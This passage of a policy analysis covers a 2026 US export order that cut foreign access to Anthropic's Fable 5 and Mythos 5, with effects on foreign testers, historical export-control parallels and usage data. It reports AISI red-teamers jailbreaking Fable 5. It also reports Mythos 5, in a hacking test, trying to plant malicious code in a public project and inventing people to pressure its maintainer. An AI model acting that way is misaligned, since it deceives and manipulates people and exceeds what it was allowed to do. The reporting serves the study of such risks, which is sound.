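The more serious objection is that Michael's argument undermines the official reason for the order. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. A Canadian customer could accept losing service as a side effect of keeping the models from Russian or Chinese intelligence. But if the purpose was to discipline Anthropic, that customer lost service to put pressure on an American company in an American dispute. The government could avoid this problem by disciplining labs with fines or testing requirements, which would harm foreign customers much less.

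Restoring access may not restore trust. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry compares the embargo to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, which came out while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

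Kerry's comparison probably exaggerates the likely damage. Snowden revealed a secret programme that had run for years, while Lutnick's order lasted 18 days and was public from the first night. The court also based its ruling on European privacy law, not on European opinion of America. But Kerry is right that a rule applying only to foreigners sends them an unwelcome message, and the government has kept the power to issue another.

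### What the critics blamed

Overcompliance can be responsible for lost trust only if people objected to something Anthropic did beyond the order. Most critics objected to other things.

| Critic | Blamed the order | Blamed Anthropic's wider cut | Blamed dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| French AI and Digital Council | Yes | No | Yes |
| Macron | Yes | No | Partly |
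| Carns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carney | No | No | Yes |
| Dean Ball, former White House adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Kerry | Yes | No | No |
| Cody | Yes | No | No |

Ball told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Cody wrote that Anthropic did what "any reasonable company would do". The British law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise thought the scope of the order made it impractical to cut off only foreigners (*Who pulls the plug*, 2026). Bertuzzi came closest to criticising the company, saying that how quickly it applied the restrictions had helped confirm Europeans' fears, though the order took effect immediately.

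Foreign critics had little reason to complain about the wider cut, because it affected Americans in the United States. A user in Lyon would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept it available to every American. Foreign distrust after 12 June therefore stems mostly from the order and from existing worries about dependence.

The wider cut may still have changed the foreign reaction. If Americans had kept Fable 5 while everyone else lost it, the discrimination would have been more visible and foreigners possibly angrier. The shutdown also gave American businesses a reason to fight the order. The heads of Nvidia and Adobe lobbied for the models' return, according to Tom's Hardware, and a trade association representing Amazon, Apple and Google wrote an open letter against the order. They might have pushed less hard if they had kept access, in which case Anthropic's overcompliance may have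 helped foreign users get the model back sooner. But the total shutdown also made the story more dramatic, and a "kill switch" that turns off a product worldwide is more frightening than a licence requirement.

The source of the distrust also affects which remedies would work. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Europe should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because an export order overrides any promise to a customer. The Oxford Internet Institute similarly argues that being a large customer gives Europe leverage over companies but much less over a government acting on security grounds. A safe harbour that let labs keep serving verified Americans would not have reassured Europeans. They would need a commitment from Washington, such as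 advance notice to allies or a published standard for when it will cut them off.

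## Records of who lost access for safety testing and research

The June order covered ordinary customers and also foreigners who test AI models for dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most important of these testers because it examines leading models before release, sometimes with their safety filters switched off. No foreign institute is known to have said publicly when it lost access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but press reports and statements by Anthropic and AISI give some of the dates.

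| Group | Before the order | First known access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tested Fable 5 | Mythos 5 by late July |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Expected Mythos 5 under an EU agreement | Mythos 5 on 10 September |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Presumably both models | Mythos 5 on 26 June, Fable 5 on 30 June |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Unclear how many had Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June |

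### Britain's testers

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the head of AISI's red team, Xander Davies, wrote on X that he and a colleague had got past its safeguards within hours of receiving access. At first they obtained harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days they could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps in a row. The Stack reported that Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Anthropic later said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which can still be true because Davies claimed only progress towards one. But AISI, a foreign institute, had produced some of the best evidence for the US government's concern, and three days after Davies's post, Lutnick's order barred it from continuing this work without a licence.

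AISI almost certainly lost access that night, along with everyone else, but it has not confirmed this. No title or summary on its blog mentions lost access or a cancelled test. AISI staff published other work over the following weeks, including a study of how AI models cheat in tests.

AISI was using Mythos 5 by 25 to 28 July, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). If AISI had access before the order, it lost that access for between 18 days and about six and a half weeks. If not, the order may only have delayed its first tests.

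If AISI had no access until 1 July, the most likely harm is that the people who knew Davies's technique best could not check the repair of Fable 5 before the public got the model back. Anthropic wrote that the American institute, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards, but it did not mention AISI or say whether the new classifier, which it had trained against Amazon's technique, also stopped Davies's.

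AISI's July tests show what a second tester can find. Its staff gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs, the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

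AISI then stopped the related tests and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. This interruption is well documented, and export controls did not cause it. The incident gives American officials a reason for caution, because AISI had left internet access open and had no live monitoring designed for the test. However, OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own incidents around the same time, so an American-only testing system would not have removed the risk.

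### Foreign employees and Glasswing partners

Anthropic's statement on the night of the order, which Willison reproduced, confirmed that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". For 14 days they needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and for 18 days they needed one to use Fable 5. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or which projects stopped. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable 5's safeguards, so any foreign nationals among them lost access to the model just as the government demanded a repair. The exclusion may have slowed work on the new classifier, but the company finished it before the controls ended.

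The order also barred foreign organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing from using Mythos 5. Partners that already had the earlier Mythos Preview presumably kept it, so they lost only the newer model's improvements.

International partners waited longer than American ones. According to Axios, Anthropic was still working with the government on 30 June to restore their access to Mythos 5, and had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In August, CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. No public list shows which foreign companies have received Mythos 5 since.

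The EU reached an agreement in early June for ENISA to use Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but the order blocked this days later. ENISA began testing the model only on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The controls had ended 72 days earlier, so the order accounts for only 18 days of the roughly three-month delay.

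The rest of the delay could reflect slow negotiations, government vetting or Anthropic's own caution. If Anthropic waited only because it feared another order, that part was overcompliance. If officials insisted on approving each partner, that part was an official restriction without a published rule.

### The security experts' letter

Cybersecurity specialists made the fullest case that the order hurt defenders. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised their open letter, which had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

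The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that Amazon's researchers had mainly got Fable 5 to judge whether code was insecure, which any model that writes secure code must be able to do. It added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that China's government probably had better private models. Attackers would therefore keep their tools while defenders lost theirs. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

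The signatories wrote that other available models could do the same work as Fable 5, but also that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the other models were as good, a security team lost little by switching to one for 18 days. Both can be true only if Fable 5 was better at tasks outside Amazon's report.

The argument is stronger for Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug. He said that only the Mythos models could turn the flaws they found into fully automated attacks. Since Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted, shutting it down took a tool only from defenders, unless an attacker had already gained access. Officials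 suspected that a China-linked group had done so. If they were right, the gap between defenders' and attackers' losses is much smaller.

The letter gives no example of a repair that defenders had to postpone, or an attack that succeeded, because they lacked the models. Its claim that there was no "real risk" to justify the order is also hard to reconcile with Davies's results. The signatories' proposals for future rules do not depend on that claim. They asked for scientific tests, a democratic rule-making process, time for companies to fix problems, and restrictions no wider than public safety requires.

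Stamos also told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", a prediction that has not come true so far. Fable 5 came back, and by September Anthropic was running a verification programme for defensive security professionals, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). American defenders have kept access but must do more to prove who they are.

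### Later models and foreign testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that no lab had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" for now. ENISA did not get it either. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

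A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if American testers had already finished testing it.

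The companies had released three more models on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identified these as the ones at issue. AISI could still test the public versions as a customer, but customers cannot switch off the safety filters to measure what a model can do without them, and a test after launch comes too late to change the launch. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had given government researchers unfinished safeguards and internal security information in earlier tests, and had changed its defences in response to their findings.

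The White House dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and it is unclear whether AISI has received that model since. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

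No export control was in force during this episode. Both companies appear to have been legally free to share their models with AISI, but AISI had no legal power to demand them, so an informal request was enough to interrupt the tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before that request became public, and may already have received the request by then. If Anthropic was instead guessing what officials wanted, the June order had probably made it more cautious than anyone had asked it to be.

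Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it could not override an American order against sharing the model. A lab subject to both would have to leave Britain out of the launch. A University of Surrey paper recommended instead that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on contracts with companies. Such a guarantee would at least bind the government that made the September request.

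### Joint tests and international rules

Access for foreign testers also affects whether countries can agree on rules for AI, because governments rarely accept limits based on evidence they cannot check. Suppose several countries agree that no lab may release a model able to shut down a power grid on its own. If only American officials can test American models before release, France has to trust the US government that each model passes, and China is unlikely to. Nuclear arms treaties often include inspections for the same reason.

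Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That role becomes harder if other governments believe AISI sees only what Washington allows. AISI would also be difficult to replace. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said it had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He sees the September request as an early sign of a lasting policy.

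Chatham House warned in July that restricting foreign institutes "weakens the evidence base and trusted cooperation" needed in a crisis. The evidence for this is mixed so far. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. They also jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, weeks after the order, but the model is Chinese, so they did not need an American lab's cooperation. AISI's blog lists no joint pre-release test of an American model after 2024, but the order cannot have caused that gap because it began long before June 2026.

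Other cooperation continued. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June, and an international network of government testers met in Seoul in July to work on common methods. The German Marshall Fund's article concludes that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists "remained robust" because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. No survey supports this judgement, but it fits the record of the institutes' work. However, a British tester and an American one who trust each other completely may still be unable to examine the same model.

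The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The export order evidently did not stop the two main rivals from talking, which suggests that unilateral controls do not prevent diplomacy altogether. But China had no approved access to Mythos 5 to lose, and the two governments can meet without showing each other a model. The dialogue therefore does not yet show whether they could verify a limit on AI if they agreed to one.

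## History and usage data on foreign substitutes

Foreign customers who leave an American model may also lose the testing, filtering and monitoring that come with it. They can move to a substitute, which is a model, chip or service that people adopt because a controlled one is unavailable or may become so. Four days after the June order, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might give a big boost to open-source models, including those of the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot.

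American export controls on satellites, encryption and AI chips had already created opportunities for foreign suppliers. Those suppliers gained partly from the rules themselves and partly from American companies turning down sales they could legally have made.

### Satellites after 1999

The strictest US export rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department applies to military goods. In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites from ITAR to the Commerce Department's milder rules. The same year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, and two American manufacturers allegedly helped China find the causes of that failure and an earlier one. Critics in Congress feared that this advice had helped China's missile programme. Congress put satellites back under ITAR from 1999, and they stayed there until 2014.

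American manufacturers then lost market share, though estimates of how much vary widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reports that their share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* shows their share of commercial satellites falling from 83% to 50%. Issue Number One (2012) quotes an industry association's figures of 75% of all satellite sales in 1995 and 25% in 2005.

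Some customers said openly that the rules had deterred them. In 2003 the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. The French manufacturer Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly contained no ITAR-controlled American parts and could therefore be launched on a Chinese rocket. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

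Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that people have blamed the rules for too much of the decline in the American share. While satellites were still under ITAR, that share recovered to 69% in 2013, higher than before 1999. The decline also coincided with a crash in the telecommunications industry that bankrupted several American satellite companies. And the statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so the high American shares of 1996 to 1998 mostly reflect orders from the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied.

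The same delay weakens the story about Alcatel. Its first ITAR-free satellite to launch on a Chinese rocket did so in April 2005, so if the 2004 figure measures revenue, none of the doubling came from such satellites. Alcatel's successor had dropped the ITAR-free line by 2013, and a State Department investigation found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" model had contained controlled American parts all along.

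Hoffner's figures show that the industry lost market share only temporarily, but a temporary loss can still be large. Companies told the government that licensing problems cost them about $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006, around 17% of the industry's foreign sales. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to estimate high.

Some of the lost sales came from the companies' own caution. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, 514 organisations said that export rules had harmed them, and 336 of these had avoided exporting items under ITAR. One large company had a chance to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products. The customer said the magnets were not controlled, but the company found the rules hard to decipher and "took a conservative view at our own loss". If the customer was right, this was overcompliance. In the same survey, 201 organisations had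 avoided exports under Commerce's milder rules. When asked why, 27 of them mentioned ITAR, so some had probably confused the two sets of rules.

The Space Review estimated that American satellite manufacturers lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion between 1999 and about 2005. Of that, $1.5 billion to $3 billion came from Chinese customers who stopped buying American satellites, and $1 billion to $3 billion came from three to six contracts outside China for which American companies chose not to make competitive bids. This gives a rough split between losses from the export rules and losses from companies' caution, with caution accounting for 40% to 50% of the total.

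That is probably an upper limit on the share due to overcompliance. Some companies may have been right to expect that a licence would arrive too late to win the contract, in which case they lost the sale because of the rule itself. The estimate is also based on conversations with satellite executives and leaves out customers such as Arabsat that went elsewhere on their own initiative.

### Encryption in the 1990s

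Encryption software resembles AI models more closely than satellites do, because a foreign programmer can write it without a factory. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports 805 encryption products made outside the United States, from 35 countries, found by searching the web, trade magazines and mailing lists. A survey in December 1997 had found 656, so the number grew by more than a fifth in about a year and a half. Britain made the most, with 139, and Germany was second with 104. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

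At least 167 of the foreign products used encryption stronger than the 56-bit standard of the time. These products are the most relevant evidence because American rules specifically restricted strong encryption. A customer in Munich could buy it from dozens of suppliers that did not need an American licence.

The count does not show how many of these products existed because of the American rules. Most of the new ones protected email and other communications, and the growth of the internet would have created demand for them anyway. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that separating the causes would require combining their data with economic measures. The count also gives every product equal weight, regardless of sales. A US government study in 1996 had found that American companies still dominated the world software market. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed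 the controls, partly funded the 1999 survey.

The German company Brokat is the best example of a substitute that got its start because of the rules. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half the European internet banking market. Encryption made up at most 10% of its revenue, so the American rule on one component had helped a foreign company sell a much larger product. Something similar could happen with AI if a company that loses access to an American model buys a foreign one and then buys its data storage and office software from the same supplier.

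Excess caution is harder to find in this case. The 1996 government study suggested that export rules had discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The rules did not limit domestic sales, so a company that put weak encryption in every copy to avoid maintaining two versions left its American customers with less protection than the law allowed. Nobody measured how often this happened, and the cost of a second version may have mattered more than fear of breaking the law.

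Foreign companies also exaggerated the rules. Some advertised that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption, and local suppliers and even governments told customers that all American products had a back door for US officials. American companies could lose these customers even if they served everyone the rules allowed.

The US government loosened its encryption export rules in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, wrote in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that the new system relied on a review before sale and reports after export. Officials kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and nations of concern.

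### AI chips

Huawei makes the main Chinese substitute for the advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Its 2026 output would equal about 23 million H100s, a chip it began shipping in 2022, while Huawei's would equal about 880,000, or less than 4% as much computing power.

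Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of those chips, or a third, depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 may also be a little high. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), an item on a Chinese investor news site, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, 38% of that estimate.

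DeepSeek already serves customers on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model handles substantial traffic on the new Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the typical reply began in about a quarter of a second. DeepSeek also published the code it uses under a licence that lets other companies adopt it.

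Training a model on Chinese chips is much harder than running one. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Huawei Ascend chips for answering users and eight to ten for training. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible, but LongCat performs below the leading models. In mid-2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot still appeared to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

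American controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to make this effort, and Beijing has also pushed them to make it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers are allowed to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeys both rules can hardly use an H200 anywhere. Analysts at Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% within a few years, and blamed both governments.

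Overcompliance probably contributed little to the use of foreign substitutes, because Nvidia wanted to keep selling and two governments stopped it. Overcompliance could matter more if data centre owners in Southeast Asia now refuse small Chinese tenants whom the November chip rule lets them serve. Some of those tenants might turn to Huawei, but the rule is too recent to have affected the figures for 2026.

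### Model use before and after June 2026

The most detailed public figures on which AI models developers use come from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to many models. It measures usage in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the June order. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in April that Chinese open-weight labs handled more than half of the tokens it tracked, up from almost nothing a year earlier. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row by 22 November. That streak therefore began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

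OpenRouter's weekly figures for June are the most direct data on the suspension. The third row of the table covers the first full week without Fable 5.

| Week | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | Share of Z.ai's GLM models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 to 8 June | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% |
| 9 to 15 June | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% |
| 16 to 22 June | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
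| 23 to 29 June | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but about half of that drop only reversed the gain from Fable 5's launch. Its token volume stayed more than a fifth above the pre-launch level, so most customers seem to have switched to Anthropic's other models or used them all along. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in the same week that the effect of the suspension should have appeared, and GLM would have taken some share from every competitor even without the suspension. Anthropic's share might have kept rising if Fable 5 had stayed available, so its true loss could be larger than the drop in the table.

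Chinese models continued to gain after Fable 5 came back. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones in the week of 7 to 13 September, almost three to one. In the week of 16 to 22 November, the nine most popular models included six Chinese models, which processed 111.2 trillion tokens, and three American ones, which processed 19.2 trillion, nearly six to one. The November figures cover only those nine models, so the two weeks may not be fully comparable.

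Price explains this growth better than the June order does. Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies used reached a record 58% by mid-July (Fortune, 2026). The order was aimed at foreigners, so these companies had little to fear from it, and they had regained access to Fable 5 two weeks earlier. They still chose Chinese models for many tasks because those models were cheaper.

AI agents have made the price per token more important to developers because agents send far more text than a person would type. An agent is a program that works through a task on its own and may call a model dozens of times, rereading its earlier work each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Over the same period, the weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion.

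Token counts also exaggerate how much business the American labs have lost. Codesota notes that the most expensive companies charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as others. At the November ratio, American models would bring in as much revenue as Chinese ones if they cost only about six times as much per token on average. An article on a Chinese state news site, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of customers' spending on programming, the largest category on OpenRouter, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

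Fable 5 was too expensive for much everyday work. In July billing data from the payment company Ramp, which Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of companies' spending on Anthropic's models. Fable 5 accounted for at most 8.3%, even though it was available all month. Suspending it therefore put less business at risk than one would expect from its fame.

OpenRouter covers an unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing a line of code. Its figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT, large companies that buy directly from a lab, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers.

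A better test would compare American and foreign customers' use of American models after 1 July. Both groups lost Fable 5 on the same night and got it back on the same day, but only foreign customers had reason to expect another order that excluded them. If foreign use fell relative to American use, fear of the US government would be the likely cause. If both groups cut back equally, lower prices elsewhere or a general fear of sudden shutdowns would explain it better. OpenRouter could probably run this test, since it can tell which of its customers are American companies.

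### Procurement and public spending

European governments had started replacing American suppliers before the suspension. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved public-sector systems off Microsoft. She attributes this to wider distrust of Washington, including over tariffs and its demand for Greenland.

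Companies talked about switching after June, but there is little evidence that many did. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026), the head of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud says "the conversation has changed", though his company would benefit from customers switching. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says that European businesses have no ready alternative. In a survey by CUDO Compute, another cloud company, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home markets, but 43% of organisations said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty.

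Anthropic's growth makes lost customers hard to detect. The company said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Even if a tenth of its European customers had left because of the order, its revenue there could still have risen quickly.

The EU's largest spending plan, the Technological Sovereignty Package, cannot be an effect of the order because the European Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It also aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, so the €422 billion is a target rather than a public budget.

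The target is also small by industry standards, at about $49 billion a year for the whole EU. Shamir put Meta's planned capital spending in 2026 at $125 billion and noted that Meta's models still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The proposed purchasing rules would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

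The order may still affect the package. If governments agree to fund more of it or raise the 10% share, the suspension will be one plausible reason, but tariffs and other disputes with Washington will be equally plausible. The ministers' stated reasons for each change would therefore be better evidence of its cause than its date.

France came closest to committing new public money, but Macron's promise at the G7 summit applied only if cooperation with Washington failed. By 16 June, four days after the suspension, the French lab Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. A deal of that size usually takes longer than that to arrange, so the talks probably began before the suspension, although the sudden interest in European AI may have helped Mistral's negotiating position.

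### Safeguards on the substitutes

Whether customers who leave American labs end up with ungoverned AI depends on where they go and who runs the model, though critics of the order often assume that they do.

| Substitute | Safeguards | Outside testing | Main legal duties | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American lab's hosted model | Training, plus filters on the lab's servers | Before release, if the lab agrees | US law and the customer's local law | The lab, within hours |
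| A European lab's hosted model | Training, plus any filters the lab adds | Before release, if the lab agrees | EU and national law | The lab, within hours |
| An open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | Training, plus any filters the host adds | By anyone after release | The host's and customer's local law | Each host, for its own customers |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computers | Training only, which the user can change | By anyone after release | Mostly general law, such as laws against hacking | Nobody but the user |

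Customers who replaced Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models stayed under much the same oversight. The Chinese models on OpenRouter also run on a company's servers, and that company can keep records, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Hosts vary in whether they do this, but a government can regulate them. US officials may have more power over a Chinese model hosted by an American company than over one that its developer serves from Beijing.

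A model that a capable user runs privately and modifies can fairly be called "ungoverned". No company sees the requests, so nobody can notice and report a pattern of attacks, which Anthropic promised to do after the suspension. Officials also cannot measure how much activity has moved to such models, and bank supervisors have the same problem with informal money brokers. Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro if someone found a serious fault in it.

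Open weights make outside testing easier because testers such as Britain's AISI do not have to rely on an American lab's cooperation, which a White House request was enough to interrupt in September. University researchers can also test an open-weight model and study its internal workings as well as its answers. But testing that starts after the weights are public cannot prevent their release.

An open-weight developer can also restrict its own model, as Moonshot did by leaving hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Unlike a filter, this kind of safeguard goes wherever the weights go, and a user cannot simply switch it off.

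It is still only partial protection, because a determined user can collect hacking data and train the model further on it, and general programming skill is useful for attacks even without such data. Moonshot also made this choice voluntarily and only for hacking. China's registration and export rules do not give a foreign government a say in what a Chinese lab releases.

Chips also affect governance. A company that runs an American model on American chips depends on at least two businesses that US officials can order to stop serving it, while one that runs DeepSeek's weights on Huawei's chips, using the code DeepSeek published, may depend on none. TechNode reported in December that Huawei Cloud was offering Ascend 950 computing in overseas markets, so this is possible outside China too. If many customers did this, the United States would lose its ability to withhold AI from anyone, including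 dangerous users.

### Limits on switching

Some customers stay with American labs because the labs' models are more capable. American labs still lead on the hardest tasks, according to Fortune, and Shamir puts open models a few months behind. He adds that most work in the European economy does not need the best model. Customers with unusually difficult problems, such as security teams searching for flaws in large programs, would therefore lose the most by switching. Even for them, the gap depends on the task, since Kimi K2.7 had already found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's report.

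Computing power is a tighter limit. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Nolan, so European labs have much less computing power to train or serve rival models. China's supply is also small compared with America's. One of its large sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Any Ascend chips that Huawei rents to customers abroad are unavailable to DeepSeek and other Chinese labs.

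Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, or weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 11 chips. At the roughly $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, those chips cost $220,000, not counting servers, electricity and engineers.

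A bank or an intelligence service can afford to run the large model itself, but a charity in Nairobi or a ten-person software company cannot, and will either run a smaller, weaker model or pay a hosting company to run the large one. Governments that want safeguards on substitutes could therefore reach many ordinary users by regulating a fairly small number of hosts. Such regulation would not reach well-funded users, including the foreign intelligence services that Lutnick's order was meant to stop.
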